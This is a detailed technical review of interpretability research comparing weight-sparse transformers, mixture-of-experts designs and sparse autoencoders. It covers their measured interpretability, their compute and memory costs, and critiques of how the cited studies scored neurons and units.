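In July 2026, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim tested whether a short description could predict when a single nonzero weight matters anywhere in ordinary text, rather than on a chosen task (*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*).

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim set one weight in a feed-forward layer to zero and recorded where the model's predictions changed. They gave the most affected passages to a language model, which wrote 100 possible conditions for when the weight matters, each as a short Python function. To test a condition, they restored the weight only where the condition was true. The condition passed if this undid at least 75% of the damage to the model's predictions, while restoring the weight everywhere else undid at most 25%. It also had to be true for no more than half of the tokens, since a condition that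 is nearly always true would explain nothing.

One weight in a model from Gao and colleagues mattered when the current token was "import" or "from". Removing the weight made the model worse. Restoring it at those tokens undid essentially all the damage, while restoring it elsewhere undid almost none.

The table gives the percentage of nonzero weights with a successful description. The last column counts only weights whose descriptions reliably passed on ten further samples of text.

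| Model | Same text | New text | Ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, sparse | 37.3 | 35.3 | 15.0 |
| Drori, sparse | 21.4 | 17.2 | 9.6 |
| Drori, dense | 13.2 | 9.0 | 1.5 |
| Pythia-70m, dense | 12.0 | 5.0 | 0.4 |

The stricter tests reduced the percentages most for dense models, so many of those models' apparent successes depended on the particular text used. The two Drori models give the fairest comparison because both were trained on the same stories. However, they probably differ in width too, since the sparse one, with about 98% of its weights set to zero, has a residual stream of 1,024 channels and the dense one has 128. The sixfold difference may therefore come from sparsity, width or both.

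The absolute percentages depend heavily on the method. Using a different language model to write the descriptions changed them by up to 30 points, although the four models stayed in the same order. The conditions can refer only to nearby tokens, so a weight that matters throughout a quoted string would fail. But a successful description specifies only when a weight matters, not what it does.

Descriptions of weights can be more precise than descriptions of neurons. One neuron in the sparse code model responds mainly to numbers and has nine nonzero input weights. In a dense model with a residual stream of the same width, it would have 2,048 to examine. Some of the nine weights matter for one-digit numbers, others for two-digit or three-digit numbers.

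### Why the zeros save so little compute

Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models take 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train and run as dense models of similar ability. Most of the multiplications are by zero. If a sparse model needed as many nonzero weights as a dense one to reach the same loss, and the computer multiplied by the zeros too, keeping 1 weight in 100 would take 100 times as much compute, and keeping 1 in 1,000 would take 1,000 times as much. Drori's widest sparse model had 0.9 million nonzero weights, fewer than the dense model's 1.4 million, but about 450 million weights including the zeros.

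Graphics processors are built to multiply dense blocks of numbers. They load each block whole from memory and pass it to specialised circuits called tensor cores. If 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero, a block of 128 by 256 weights contains only about 33 nonzero ones. On Nvidia's H100, tensor cores can perform about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. The processor's general-purpose circuits can skip the zeros, but they perform only about 60 trillion operations per second.

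Skipping zeros should therefore save time only when fewer than about 6% of the weights are nonzero (60/989). In practice, Gao and colleagues found that the general-purpose circuits were faster only when fewer than 1% of the weights were nonzero, because fetching scattered numbers takes extra time. The 2:4 pattern that Kong and colleagues used can at most double the speed.

Another problem is that skipping the zeros could make training at most three times as fast. Each matrix needs three equally large multiplications in a training step, and only two of them involve the weights. Even if those two took no time, the third would remain. It calculates the gradient for the weights by multiplying activations by error signals, neither of which is nearly as sparse as the weights. The program needs gradients for the missing connections too, because it uses them to choose which connections to restore.

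The other two obstacles are memory and the dense start to training. Adam keeps running averages for every weight, including those set to zero, and training got noticeably worse when Gao and colleagues stored only the most important averages. The fraction of nonzero weights falls steadily from 100% to nearly zero over the first half of training, so it averages about 25% over the whole run. Even a program that never multiplied by zero would therefore do about a quarter of the arithmetic of dense training.

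Gao and colleagues think that better engineering can overcome much of this:

- **Gradients.** A program could estimate which missing connections are worth restoring, or check them only occasionally.
- **Memory.** Other training methods don't need two running averages for every weight.
- **The dense start.** In some of their experiments, a much faster reduction in nonzero weights gave a similar final loss.
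- **Wasted neurons.** Many neurons never become active, and restarting them could make better use of the model's size.

They tried some of these changes but set most aside because those would have made it harder to try new ideas quickly. Drori's code already trains models about three times as fast as theirs in Drori's tests.

Gao and colleagues regard another part of the slowdown as fundamental. A processor that handles scattered weights must route each one separately to the circuit that uses it. The wiring takes up chip space that a dense processor can use for arithmetic, so even specialised hardware couldn't make sparse operations as fast as dense ones. An H100 performs dense operations about 16 times as fast as sparse ones. A sparse model with as many nonzero weights as a dense one would take about 16 times as long whenever arithmetic was the bottleneck, even if its program wasted no operations.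 They therefore don't expect their method to produce interpretable models that compete with the best dense ones.

### Using dense models as a starting point

Sparse models could still help explain dense ones. Gao and colleagues trained some sparse models together with bridges, which translate between the sparse model's activations and those of an existing dense model before each attention and feed-forward layer. Training also required that a computation could begin in one model, cross a bridge, and finish in the other with nearly the same prediction.

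In a four-layer example, the researchers changed a sparse model's channel for the type of quotation mark and used a bridge to make the corresponding change in the dense model. The dense model then became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark. A second example, about when a line of code should end in a colon, worked less well. These experiments suggest that some channels of the sparse model correspond to directions in the dense one, but they cover only two simple features. Using a bridge also still requires the compute to train a sparse model.

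In *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) converted a dense model into a sparse one instead of training one from scratch. They approximated each of the 48 attention and feed-forward matrices in GPT-2 small as the product of two sparse matrices, which creates intermediate units with few connections. They then adjusted the remaining nonzero weights with a little more training. The resulting model had 26.8 million nonzero weights and a loss of 3.44. A model with as many nonzero weights, trained from scratch with the method of Gao and colleagues, had a loss of 3.45. The conversion used 20.6 million tokens, and training from scratch used 2.9 billion.

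This comparison leaves out the cost of training GPT-2, which is reasonable only if the aim is to explain a model that already exists. The matrices were also far less sparse than those of Gao and colleagues. They had about one-third as many nonzero weights as the original matrices, while only 1 in 100 or 1 in 1,000 weights was nonzero in Gao and colleagues' models. In one analysis, the output matrices of the 12 feed-forward layers had 9,208 intermediate units in total, or about 767 each, no more than the length of GPT-2's residual stream. The method therefore provides sparse connections without much extra width. Yan and colleagues caution against assuming that every unit is monosemantic.

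Neither approach has made very sparse training work at large scale. Sheng and Fu's sparsest models had about 42 million nonzero weights, but these were 10% of the total, and the models learned only a narrow set of proofs. Gao and colleagues say it is a challenge to keep weight-sparse models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. For comparison, the blocks of GPT-2 small have 85 million weights.

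## Mixture-of-experts models, released and purpose-built

Very sparse weights have worked only in small models so far, but mixtures of experts are already the usual design for large language models. Developers adopted them to save compute, and Elhage and colleagues expected them to have less superposition too.

### Toy networks with a router

Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson (2025), in *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts*, tested this in toy networks. Each expert, like the first toy model of Elhage and colleagues, compresses a list of features into fewer dimensions and then reconstructs it. A router picks k experts for each input, and the output is the sum of their reconstructions, weighted by the router's scores. In the main comparison, every network had 100 features and 20 dimensions in total. The dense network kept all 20 dimensions together, while the mixtures divided them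 among 4, 10 or 20 experts.

The dense network represented more features than it had dimensions, while the mixtures represented about as many features as dimensions. Mixtures with more experts represented fewer features per dimension. Chaudhari and colleagues attribute this to the router, which divides the features among the experts. When only one expert runs at a time, a feature can interfere only with the few others in its own expert.

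They conclude that sparser routing is associated with less superposition, but their main comparison varied the number of experts while keeping the share of active experts at 20–25%. That share did fall as experts were added in some tiny networks with two or three features, because these networks always ran one expert. Superposition was also lower there, but each added expert also added dimensions, so a network with three features and three one-dimensional experts had a dimension for every feature.

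The score may also exaggerate the trend. To get the number of features per dimension, Chaudhari and colleagues weight each expert by how much the router uses it, add up the results and divide by k, the number of experts that run. They describe the weight both as the probability that the expert runs and as its average router score. Dividing by k is correct only for the probabilities, because they add up to k while the router scores add up to 1. If they used the router scores, the result is too low for networks that run several experts. The mixtures with 4, 10 and 20 experts ran 1, 2 and 5 of them respectively, so part of the decline could come from the formula.

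The dense network also had the lowest loss at every level of feature sparsity, although the gap narrowed as the number of experts grew. In this study, "monosemantic" means only that features overlap little. The squeezed list has no activation function, so the result doesn't show that single neurons represent single features.

### Probing the neurons of released models

Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, looked for the same effect in six mixtures and six dense language models that other developers had released. They used k-sparse probing, the method Gurnee and colleagues had used to compare models of different sizes. For a concept such as "this token consists of digits", it works as follows:

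1. Collect 5,000 tokens, half with the concept and half without, and record the neurons' activations for each.
2. For every neuron, calculate the difference between its average activation with the concept and without it. A neuron that averages 2.0 on digits and 0.1 on other tokens has a difference of 1.9.
3. Keep the k neurons with the largest differences.
4. Train a simple classifier on three-quarters of the tokens to detect the concept from those k neurons alone.
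5. Calculate the classifier's F1 score on the remaining quarter.

If one neuron scores nearly as well as 64, the model probably has a neuron that detects the concept. If the score rises steeply as more neurons are used, the concept is spread over many neurons.

Herbst and colleagues tested 58 concepts: 16 parts of speech, 12 elements of LaTeX (a typesetting language), 20 elements of program code, and 10 simple properties of text, such as containing a capital letter. They probed every layer of the dense models and every expert in every layer of the mixtures. They reported the best result for each concept and each k.

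The mixtures scored higher than dense models with similar numbers of active parameters, and the gap was largest at k = 1. In Herbst and colleagues' plots, the average scores range from about 0.8 to 1 across all models and from about 0.9 to 1 among the mixtures. Mixtral-8x7B, which runs a quarter of its experts, scored lower than Qwen3-30B-A3B, which runs about 6%.

OLMoE-1B-7B, a mixture with 7 billion parameters of which about 1 billion are active, also beat the dense OLMo-7B. Herbst and colleagues take this as strong evidence that sparse routing matters more than size. But OLMoE has about three times as many neurons as OLMo-7B, with roughly the same total parameters. OLMo-7B has 32 layers of 11,008 neurons, or about 350,000. OLMoE has 16 layers with 64 experts of 1,024 neurons each, or about 1.05 million. The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of routing from that of width.

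### How the router and luck could raise the scores

Each expert's probe used only the tokens that the router had sent to that expert. Suppose a neuron detects digits perfectly, but only a tenth of all digit tokens reach its expert. The neuron misses the other nine-tenths, but its F1 score is still 1 because the test excludes them. In the chess study by Yang and colleagues, such misses did lower a neuron's score.

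The router can also make the test easier by changing the mix of tokens an expert receives. In a balanced sample, a classifier that always answers "yes" has an F1 score of 0.67. If 95% of the tokens that reach an expert have the concept, the same classifier scores 0.97. In that case the router has done nearly all the sorting, and a neuron with a high score may have contributed nothing.

Herbst and colleagues say they deliberately left out tokens not routed to the expert, to measure what the expert itself represents, and they acknowledge that the router has already filtered the tokens that remain. This is reasonable for understanding a neuron inside an active expert, since an expert that isn't chosen contributes nothing. But a neuron in a dense layer processes every token, so counting an expert's neurons as zero on tokens it doesn't receive would make the two scores more comparable.

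Reporting only the best expert also favours models with more candidates, as coverage did in the chess study. The dense models have 16 to 36 candidate layers. The table shows the number of experts in each mixture, including any that run for every token.

| Mixture | Experts per layer | Active share | Neurons per expert | Experts in all layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral-8x7B | 8 | 25% | 14,336 | 256 |
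| gpt-oss-20b | 32 | 12.5% | 2,880 | 768 |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 64 | 12.5% | 1,024 | 1,024 |
| ERNIE-4.5-21B-A3B | 66 | 12% | 1,536 | 1,848 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 65 | 8% | 1,536 | 3,055 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 128 | 6% | 768 | 6,144 |

The models with the sparsest routing also have the most experts, so a trend with sparsity could partly result from having more attempts at a good score. Experts in sparser models also receive fewer tokens, which makes their scores noisier and a good score by chance more likely.

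To see how large the effect could be, suppose every probe in every model has a true accuracy of 90% and routers spread tokens evenly. Each expert in Qwen3-30B-A3B then receives about 312 of the 5,000 tokens, of which 78 are for testing. The chance of getting all 78 right is 0.9⁷⁸, or about 1 in 3,700. With 6,144 experts, the best one would usually score 100%. The best of Mixtral's 256 experts would score about 95%. In a dense model with 36 layers, where each probe has 1,250 test tokens, the best would score about 92%. Luck alone would put the models in the reported order. Real probes differ in accuracy and aren't independent, so this example shows only that luck could explain a good deal of the result.

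Herbst and colleagues say that taking the best result lets them compare the upper limits of both designs without depending on the choice of layer. They scored every probe on tokens it wasn't trained on, which prevents a probe from scoring well by memorising its training tokens. But the best expert could still have been selected because it scored well by chance, since they describe no third set of tokens for choosing the expert.

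Herbst and colleagues compared Mixtral with Pythia-12b and GLM-4.7-Flash with Llama-3.2-3B, and the models in each pair also had different developers and training data. The researchers don't claim that experts are entirely monosemantic. Yang and colleagues' test of MoE-X remains better evidence about typical neurons in a mixture, because they sampled neurons at random.

### Describing a whole expert

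If individual neurons are hard to describe, a whole expert might be a more convenient unit. Herbst and colleagues had Gemini 3 Flash Preview describe hundreds of experts, each from 20 passages in which the expert changed the residual stream most. Gemini then used each description to tell 10 more such passages from 10 that belonged to other experts. Most descriptions reached an F1 score above 0.8. One expert in OLMoE closes brackets in LaTeX formulas, and another completes terms from role-playing games.

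They also wrote new sentences to fit the descriptions of 30 experts. The matching expert was usually among the eight that contributed most to the expected word. The router left an expert out on 80% of the sentences written for other experts. That is below the 87.5% expected for a randomly chosen expert, since OLMoE runs 8 of its 64 experts.

Evidence in *RouterInterp* (2026) suggests, by contrast, that each expert handles a collection of narrow, unrelated features rather than one coherent subject. On gpt-oss-20b, descriptions based on such collections predicted routing decisions 57% more accurately than earlier methods based on token statistics.

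The two findings may be compatible, since Herbst and colleagues looked only at the passages where an expert had its strongest effects, which can hide the other things it does. For example, one OLMoE expert was described as completing common abbreviations because 11 of the 20 passages contained "i.e.". But it also completed file paths, web addresses and words such as "jungle" and "answers", and the description scored only 0.46. An expert that does several unrelated things isn't monosemantic, though it can still be useful to an engineer deciding which part of a model to inspect.

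### Experts that write to separate coordinates

In a standard mixture, each chosen expert produces a full-length vector, and the layer adds these vectors together, so the outputs of experts that specialise in different things still overlap in the residual stream. In *Mixture of Wide Experts*, Mankash, Prasad and colleagues (2026) use experts that each read the whole residual stream but write to their own part of it.

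Their main models have a residual stream of 768 numbers, or coordinates, and 768 experts per layer, of which 38 run for each token. Each expert has eight neurons. If αₑ is the router's weight for expert e, coordinate e of the layer's output is

yₑ = αₑ uₑ(x)

where uₑ(x) is a single number. If the router doesn't choose expert e, coordinate e of the output is zero.

Mankash and colleagues first tried a similar design on an artificial task with 32 hidden causes. Each cause made certain bits in a 256-bit input likely to be on, and the network had to predict a second set of bits with the same cause. Dense networks, standard mixtures and the new design all predicted about 97.8% of the bits correctly. In both kinds of mixture, the choice of expert depended on the cause to a similar degree. But the new design concentrated information about each cause more in single coordinates, so routing by cause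 wasn't enough by itself to keep the causes separate in the output.

They then trained language models with 19 blocks on 10 billion tokens of scientific text and code. The dense model had 455 neurons per layer, so it needed nearly the same amount of arithmetic per token as the new design.

To measure readability, a language model described each coordinate from the 20 passages with the highest values and rated how well the description fitted the next 20. Call this rating r, on a scale from 0 to 1. Some descriptions are so broad that they fit almost anything, so the judge also rated the same passages against a description of a different coordinate, which gives q. The final score is

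(r − q) / (1 − q)

It is zero when a coordinate's own description fits no better than another's.

| | Dense | Separate coordinates | Standard mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons per layer | 455 | 6,144 | 6,144 |
| Total parameters | 103.5 million | 274.2 million | 363.7 million |
| Active MACs per token | 133.2 million | 133.4 million | 137.8 million |
| Loss | 2.452 | 2.417 | 2.22 |
| Readability | 0.375 | 0.523 | 0.268 |

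The new design had slightly lower loss than the dense model and clearly higher readability, but the standard mixture had much lower loss than either. Its loss was 0.232 below the dense model's, while the new design's was only 0.035 below, about 15% as much. The standard mixture used 3% more arithmetic, which is unlikely to explain the difference, and had 33% more parameters, which may have helped. Most of the loss advantage of using experts therefore disappeared when each expert could write to only one coordinate.

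The standard mixture's low readability comes from the correction for broad descriptions. Its uncorrected rating, r, was 0.630, the highest of the three, but descriptions of other coordinates also scored 0.495 (q). More than half of its top passages were program code, so a vague description of code fitted many coordinates. In the new design, r was 0.601 and q was 0.162.

Mankash and colleagues also rotated the outputs at random, which mixes the coordinates without losing information. Rotation left the dense model's readability at 0.375 and raised the standard mixture's only from 0.268 to 0.289, so individual coordinates in these two models are no more readable than arbitrary directions. In the new design, rotation lowered readability from 0.523 to 0.384, so its coordinates are more readable than arbitrary directions.

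The improvement may come from sparsity as much as from separation. In the new design, only 38 of the 768 output coordinates can be nonzero for any given token, while nearly all are nonzero in the other two designs. A dense model that kept just the 38 largest coordinates of each output would help distinguish the two causes, but Mankash and colleagues don't report one. They also measured readability in only one trained model of each kind.

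### Compared with a sparse autoencoder

Someone who wants readable units could instead train a sparse autoencoder on the dense model's outputs. Mankash and colleagues did this at every layer, using 12,288 units with 38 active at a time. These units scored 0.489, which was within statistical uncertainty of the 0.523 for the new design's own coordinates. Training an autoencoder on the new design raised its score only slightly, to 0.556.

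The two methods have similar average scores but may describe different amounts of the model. The scores exclude the roughly 52% of the dense model's autoencoder units that never became active, but that still leaves nearly 5,900 units per layer, compared with 768 coordinates. The coordinates, however, are part of the model, so a researcher can change them directly.

In one example, the new model completed "A right angle is 90" with "degrees". Mankash and colleagues took the seven largest positive coordinate values from that prompt, multiplied them by 1.5 and added them to the model's activations for "A rectangle has four". The most likely next word changed from "sides" to "degrees". Adding the same values to 500 random sets of coordinates never had this effect. The researchers had chosen the prompts and the multiplier to make a good example.

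Another set of seven values made the new model begin a refusal for all 100 requests about building explosives, while a corresponding set for the dense model produced no additional refusals. But the dense model might have needed a larger set, because seven values are about 1% of the 722 active coordinates in the new model's 19 layers and 0.05% of the dense model's 14,592.

### Hidden neurons and output coordinates

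Standard mixture-of-experts models seem easier to interpret than dense models in Herbst and colleagues' study, but harder in Mankash and colleagues' study. The studies measured different parts of the layer. Herbst and colleagues probed the neurons inside the experts, after the activation function, while Mankash and colleagues examined the 768 numbers that the layer adds to the residual stream after combining the experts' outputs.

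For example, suppose one expert has a neuron that responds only to digits, another has one that responds only to French, and both neurons write to coordinate 5. Each neuron is monosemantic, but coordinate 5 changes for both digits and French, so a description of it would have to cover two unrelated features.

The standard mixture may have scored even lower than the dense model because more neurons can write to each output coordinate. In the dense model, 455 neurons write to each coordinate. The standard mixture activates 304 neurons per token, but these come from a pool of 6,144, all of which can write to the same coordinate across different tokens. In the new design, only the eight neurons of one expert write to each coordinate. Adding clear neurons to a layer can therefore make its output coordinates harder to read.

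The studies also selected their units differently. Herbst and colleagues looked for the best neuron for each concept, while Mankash and colleagues scored 100 coordinates from every layer, chosen without regard to clarity. Neither study applied both measurements to the same model. Mankash and colleagues didn't score the neurons inside their experts, so it is unknown whether separate outputs make those neurons clearer.

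### The price of inactive experts

Both mixtures have 6,144 neurons in each layer but do about as much arithmetic per token as 455 ordinary neurons would. A dense layer of the same kind with 6,144 neurons would need about 13 times as much. Because the experts in the new design are so small, choosing them takes more than half of the layer's arithmetic. The router compares each token with 768 experts, which takes 768 × 768 MACs, or about 590,000, while running the 38 chosen experts takes only about 467,000.

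In a speed test with specially written programs, the new design processed 218,500 tokens per second, 97.7% of the dense model's rate. The test left out the output layer, which scores possible next tokens.

Memory grows with the total number of parameters, because the router may send the next token to any expert. At two bytes per parameter, the dense model takes up about 0.2 GB, the new design 0.55 GB and the standard mixture 0.73 GB. Training them with Adam, at 16 bytes per parameter, takes 1.7, 4.4 and 5.8 GB, excluding activations. A released model like Qwen3-30B-A3B uses 6 GB of weights for each token, but about 60 GB must be available.

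Mixtures also save memory during training, because they have to store activations only for the neurons that ran, whereas a dense layer has to store them for all its neurons.

A computer that generates text for one user can avoid reading the inactive experts from memory. This saving shrinks when the computer serves many users at once, because their tokens use different experts. If each token uses a random 8 of 128 experts, 16 tokens together use about 64% of the experts in a layer, and 64 tokens use about 98%. With 64 tokens, the computer therefore reads nearly all the weights, but each expert processes only about four of the tokens.

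Each expert also trains on fewer tokens. In the training run that Mankash and colleagues plotted, the new design had a higher loss than the dense model until about 5.5 billion tokens. An earlier experiment with 10 blocks ended at about 5 billion tokens, before the new design could catch up. Its final loss was 2.961, compared with 2.891 for the dense model.

That experiment also included a dense model with as many parameters as the new design and 4,355 neurons per layer. It needed twice the arithmetic per token but trained on half as many tokens, so the total training compute was almost the same. Its loss was 2.828, the lowest of the three models. At that scale, widening the dense model was a better use of training compute than the new design, though the wide model would still need twice the arithmetic per token in use. Mankash and colleagues didn't measure how readable its neurons or output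 coordinates were.

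## Sparse autoencoders and activation functions: clearer units without a wider model

All the designs so far change the model itself. A sparse autoencoder leaves the trained model as it is and adds the width outside it. It represents the activations from one point in the model with many more units, only a few of which are active for any token.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

Let x be the list of d activations at the chosen point for one token. The encoder turns x into a longer list f of n numbers, one per unit:

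f = ReLU(Wₑ(x − b_d) + bₑ)

The decoder then tries to rebuild x from f:

x̂ = W_d f + b_d

Wₑ and W_d are weight matrices, and bₑ and b_d are learned offsets. Each column of W_d is the direction that one unit adds to the reconstruction, and the n directions together form the dictionary. Training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ

The first term is the squared error. The second is an L1 penalty, which keeps most units at zero. A larger λ gives fewer active units and a less accurate reconstruction.

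Suppose a model stores three features in two numbers, with the directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). The first number changes with all three features, so it is polysemantic. An autoencoder with three units can use the same directions in its encoder and decoder. If only the second feature is present, x is (−0.5, 0.87), and the encoder's three sums are −0.5, 1 and −0.5. After the ReLU, only the second unit is active. If two features are present at once, both of their units are active, but at half the right strength because the features interfere.

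Bricken and colleagues concluded that the loss used to train language models favours neurons that respond to several features. They expected an autoencoder to avoid this problem because it minimises squared error instead.

The L1 penalty also makes active units' values too small. If a unit's value f should be a, training minimises (a − f)² + λf, which is lowest at f = a − λ/2. With a = 1 and λ = 0.2, the unit settles at 0.9. In *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) avoided this shrinkage by replacing the penalty with TopK, which keeps exactly k units active for every token, however complex the text. A later variant, Batch TopK, fixes only the average number of active units per token across a batch.

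### From 512 neurons to 131,072 units

In 2023, Bricken and colleagues trained autoencoders on the 512 feed-forward neurons of a one-layer transformer. The autoencoders had from 512 to 131,072 units, or up to 256 per neuron. They studied one with 4,096 units most closely.

One unit in the sparse autoencoder responds to Arabic script, which makes up only 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens that activate the unit. No single neuron responds specifically to Arabic script. The neuron whose activations correlate best with the unit responds to a mixture of non-English languages, and 27 neurons contribute substantially to the unit's direction. When the researchers held the unit at its highest observed value, the model's output changed in line with this interpretation.

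To compare typical units with typical neurons, Jermyn rated a sample of 162 units and neurons without knowing which were which. The examples covered the full range of activation strengths, because many neurons seem to have one meaning if a rater sees only the strongest examples. The median score was 12 for the autoencoder's units and 0 for neurons, where 0 meant that Jermyn couldn't form a hypothesis. The researchers considered anything that scored above about 8 quite interpretable.

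They also had the language model Claude describe each unit and neuron, then use the description to pick out the tokens that the unit or neuron made more likely. Claude was right 74% of the time for units and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for guessing. Unlike the coverage scores in the chess study, these figures don't rise just because there are more candidates, since they are averages. But the comparison leaves out 460 of the 4,096 units, which were never or almost never active.

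An autoencoder might find clear patterns in text even if the model had learned nothing. As a control, Bricken and colleagues shuffled the model's weights and trained another autoencoder on the shuffled model. Many of its units responded to a single token, such as "span", but the researchers couldn't make sense of most of the others. The more complex interpretable units found in the original model therefore depend on what it has learned.

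### What a dictionary costs to train

The encoder and decoder each have dn weights, so an autoencoder has 2dn, the same as a feed-forward layer with n neurons. At 6 FLOPs per weight, training takes 12dn FLOPs per token. Most of that is multiplication by zero, since few units are active. Gao and colleagues wrote programs that skip the zeros, so only the encoder's forward pass has to process every unit. That step takes 2dn FLOPs, so training compute falls by at most a factor of six.

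The table lists the resources needed for one point in GPT-2's residual stream, where d = 768. The memory column covers the weights and Adam's running averages, at 16 bytes per weight.

| Units | Weights | Training FLOPs per token | With zeros skipped | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24,576 | 38 million | 0.23 billion | 0.04 billion | 0.6 GB |
| 131,072 | 201 million | 1.2 billion | 0.2 billion | 3.2 GB |
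| 1,000,000 | 1.5 billion | 9.2 billion | 1.5 billion | 25 GB |
| 16,000,000 | 25 billion | 147 billion | 25 billion | 393 GB |

Training GPT-2 itself takes about 0.85 billion FLOPs per token. Training a dictionary of a million units takes nearly twice that, even with the zeros skipped. Producing the activations also requires running GPT-2, and studying all 12 blocks requires at least 12 dictionaries. Reading the 3,072 neurons of a feed-forward layer instead of the residual stream quadruples the compute per unit.

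Larger dictionaries also need more training data. Gao and colleagues found that for GPT-2 small, the number of tokens an autoencoder needs before it stops improving grows roughly as n^0.6, where n is the number of units. An autoencoder with ten times as many units therefore needs about four times as many tokens and 40 times as much compute.

### Dictionaries with millions of units

In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), Templeton, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic applied sparse autoencoders with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million units to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. They read the residual stream halfway through the model, partly because it is narrower than the feed-forward layers and so takes less compute to work with. On average, fewer than 300 units were active per token. One unit responded to the Golden Gate Bridge, and many responded to the same concept in several languages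 and in images, although the autoencoders were trained only on text.

Units that weren't active for any of 10 million tokens were counted as dead. They made up 2% of the smallest dictionary, 35% of the middle one and 65% of the largest. Only about 12 million of the largest dictionary's 34 million units were active, so nearly two-thirds of its weights did nothing useful.

Gao and colleagues trained a dictionary of 16 million units on GPT-4, using 40 billion tokens. To reduce the number of dead units, they started each unit reading and writing the same direction, and added a loss term that trained dead units to predict what the active ones had missed. At the end, 7% were dead, which leaves about 15 million working units. Templeton and colleagues' dictionary had fewer working units, although it had 34 million in total. According to OpenAI's *Extracting concepts from GPT-4*, the method can scale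 to tens of millions of units.

Training such dictionaries takes little compute compared with training the largest models. When Gao and colleagues measured how error falls with compute, each autoencoder used less than a thousandth of GPT-4's training compute.

### What the reconstruction leaves out

The reconstruction is never exact. Templeton and colleagues' dictionaries explained at least 65% of the variance in Claude's activations. To test whether the missing part matters, researchers replace the real activations with the reconstruction and measure how much worse the model's predictions become.

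When Gao and colleagues replaced the model's activations at one point with the 16-million-unit dictionary's reconstructions, GPT-4's loss rose to that of a model trained with 10% of its compute. If the avoidable loss is inversely proportional to the sixth root of compute, as in Liu and Gore's account, the replacement raised it by about 47%.

Lost training compute is a more informative measure than the one Bricken and colleagues used, because it compares the altered model with a working one. They compared the damage from substitution with the damage from setting the activations to zero. By that measure, their dictionary of 4,096 units recovered 79% of the feed-forward layer's contribution, and one with 131,072 units recovered 94.5%. The GPT-4 dictionary scores 98.2%, but zeroing the residual stream ruins the model's predictions, so even a poor reconstruction gets a high score.

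Adding units to a sparse autoencoder reduces its reconstruction error, but perhaps not to zero. In one of Gao and colleagues' fits for GPT-4, about 9% of the variance stays unexplained however much compute the autoencoder uses. They suggest that some of this variance could be noise or structure that a sum of a few directions can't capture. Larger language models also need autoencoders with more units to reach the same error.

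Researchers can avoid the damage by adding the error, x − x̂, back to the reconstruction. The model then behaves exactly as before, and researchers can still change single units and observe the effect. This is enough for many experiments, but nobody knows what the error contains, and it could include a dangerous feature.

A good reconstruction also doesn't guarantee that anyone can describe the units. Gao and colleagues described each unit in a GPT-2 dictionary with short token patterns that activate it, then replaced the unit's real values with values predicted from those patterns. At best, GPT-2 then predicted text better than a model that looks only at the previous token, but the substitution lost most of what the dictionary had captured, partly because these descriptions can express only simple patterns. The researchers also acknowledge that many of the units' activations, especially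 in GPT-4, don't yet fit a single meaning.

Another limitation of an autoencoder is that it describes a layer's activations but not how the layer computed them. A transcoder instead learns to predict a feed-forward layer's output from its input, again using many units with few of them active, so it is in effect a wide, sparse layer that imitates a narrow one. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), transcoders seem to do at least as well as autoencoders on feed-forward layers. But when one team replaced all the feed-forward layers of an 18-layer model with a version of the transcoder, the most likely next token stayed the same for only about half the prompts.

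### How much polysemanticity remains

In *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2026) compared Google's Gemma-2-2B with two dictionaries trained on its activations, one with about 16,000 units and one with about 65,000. They found the 80 units with the highest average activation for each of several concepts, such as noun and verb, and calculated how many of these units the concepts shared. For four parts of speech, the overlap was about 38% in the model and 18% in the smaller dictionary. The larger dictionary had less overlap than the smaller one on all five datasets.

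A unit can respond to two concepts and still distinguish them, for example by activating weakly for one and strongly for the other. The researchers therefore also measured how far apart each unit's activations are for different concepts. Their score is 0 if the activations have the same distribution for every concept and 1 if the distributions don't overlap.

| Dataset | Model itself | 16,000 units | 65,000 units |
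|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | 0.343 | 0.539 | 0.600 |
| News topics | 0.366 | 0.650 | 0.709 |
| Emotions | 0.322 | 0.431 | 0.446 |
| Types of encyclopedia entry | 0.405 | 0.621 | 0.680 |
| Names of people, places and so on | 0.308 | 0.581 | 0.621 |

The dictionaries scored higher than the model's own "neurons" on every dataset, although none of the scores is close to 1. The scoring somewhat favours sparse units, because a unit that is active for only one concept automatically scores 1. The dictionaries were also easier to tell apart from these "neurons", which are coordinates of the residual stream and needn't have clear meanings. Bricken and colleagues ran a harder test by comparing dictionary units with feed-forward neurons.

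Fereidouni and colleagues then used the units to make the model forget a concept. Their method weakens each activation according to how likely it is to come from that concept. For news topics, accuracy fell 35 percentage points further on the target concept than on the others when they changed the model's own coordinates, and 60 points further when they used the larger dictionary.

The larger dictionary in the table had fewer active units on average than the smaller one (93 versus 116), so its higher scores could come from either its size or its sparsity. But in the forgetting test, another dictionary of 65,000 units, with 197 active, still beat the smaller one on four of the five datasets. More units therefore seem to help even when the activations are less sparse.

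### Units that change with the dictionary

Units in a small dictionary often split into several in a larger one. If the small dictionary listed the model's real features, the larger one should only add missing features. Bricken and colleagues' dictionary of 512 units had one unit for base64, a way of writing data as strings of letters and digits. Their dictionary of 4,096 units had three, one of which responded mainly to digits, and the one with 16,384 units had many more. One of the larger dictionaries had more than a hundred units for the word "the" in different contexts.

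They don't regard this as a serious problem. They conjecture that the model has a very large set of specific features, with similar ones pointing in similar directions. A small dictionary would then summarise each group with one unit, and a larger one would divide the group among several units. If they are right, the exact number of units matters less, but researchers also can't count units to learn how many features a model has or how many neurons it would need.

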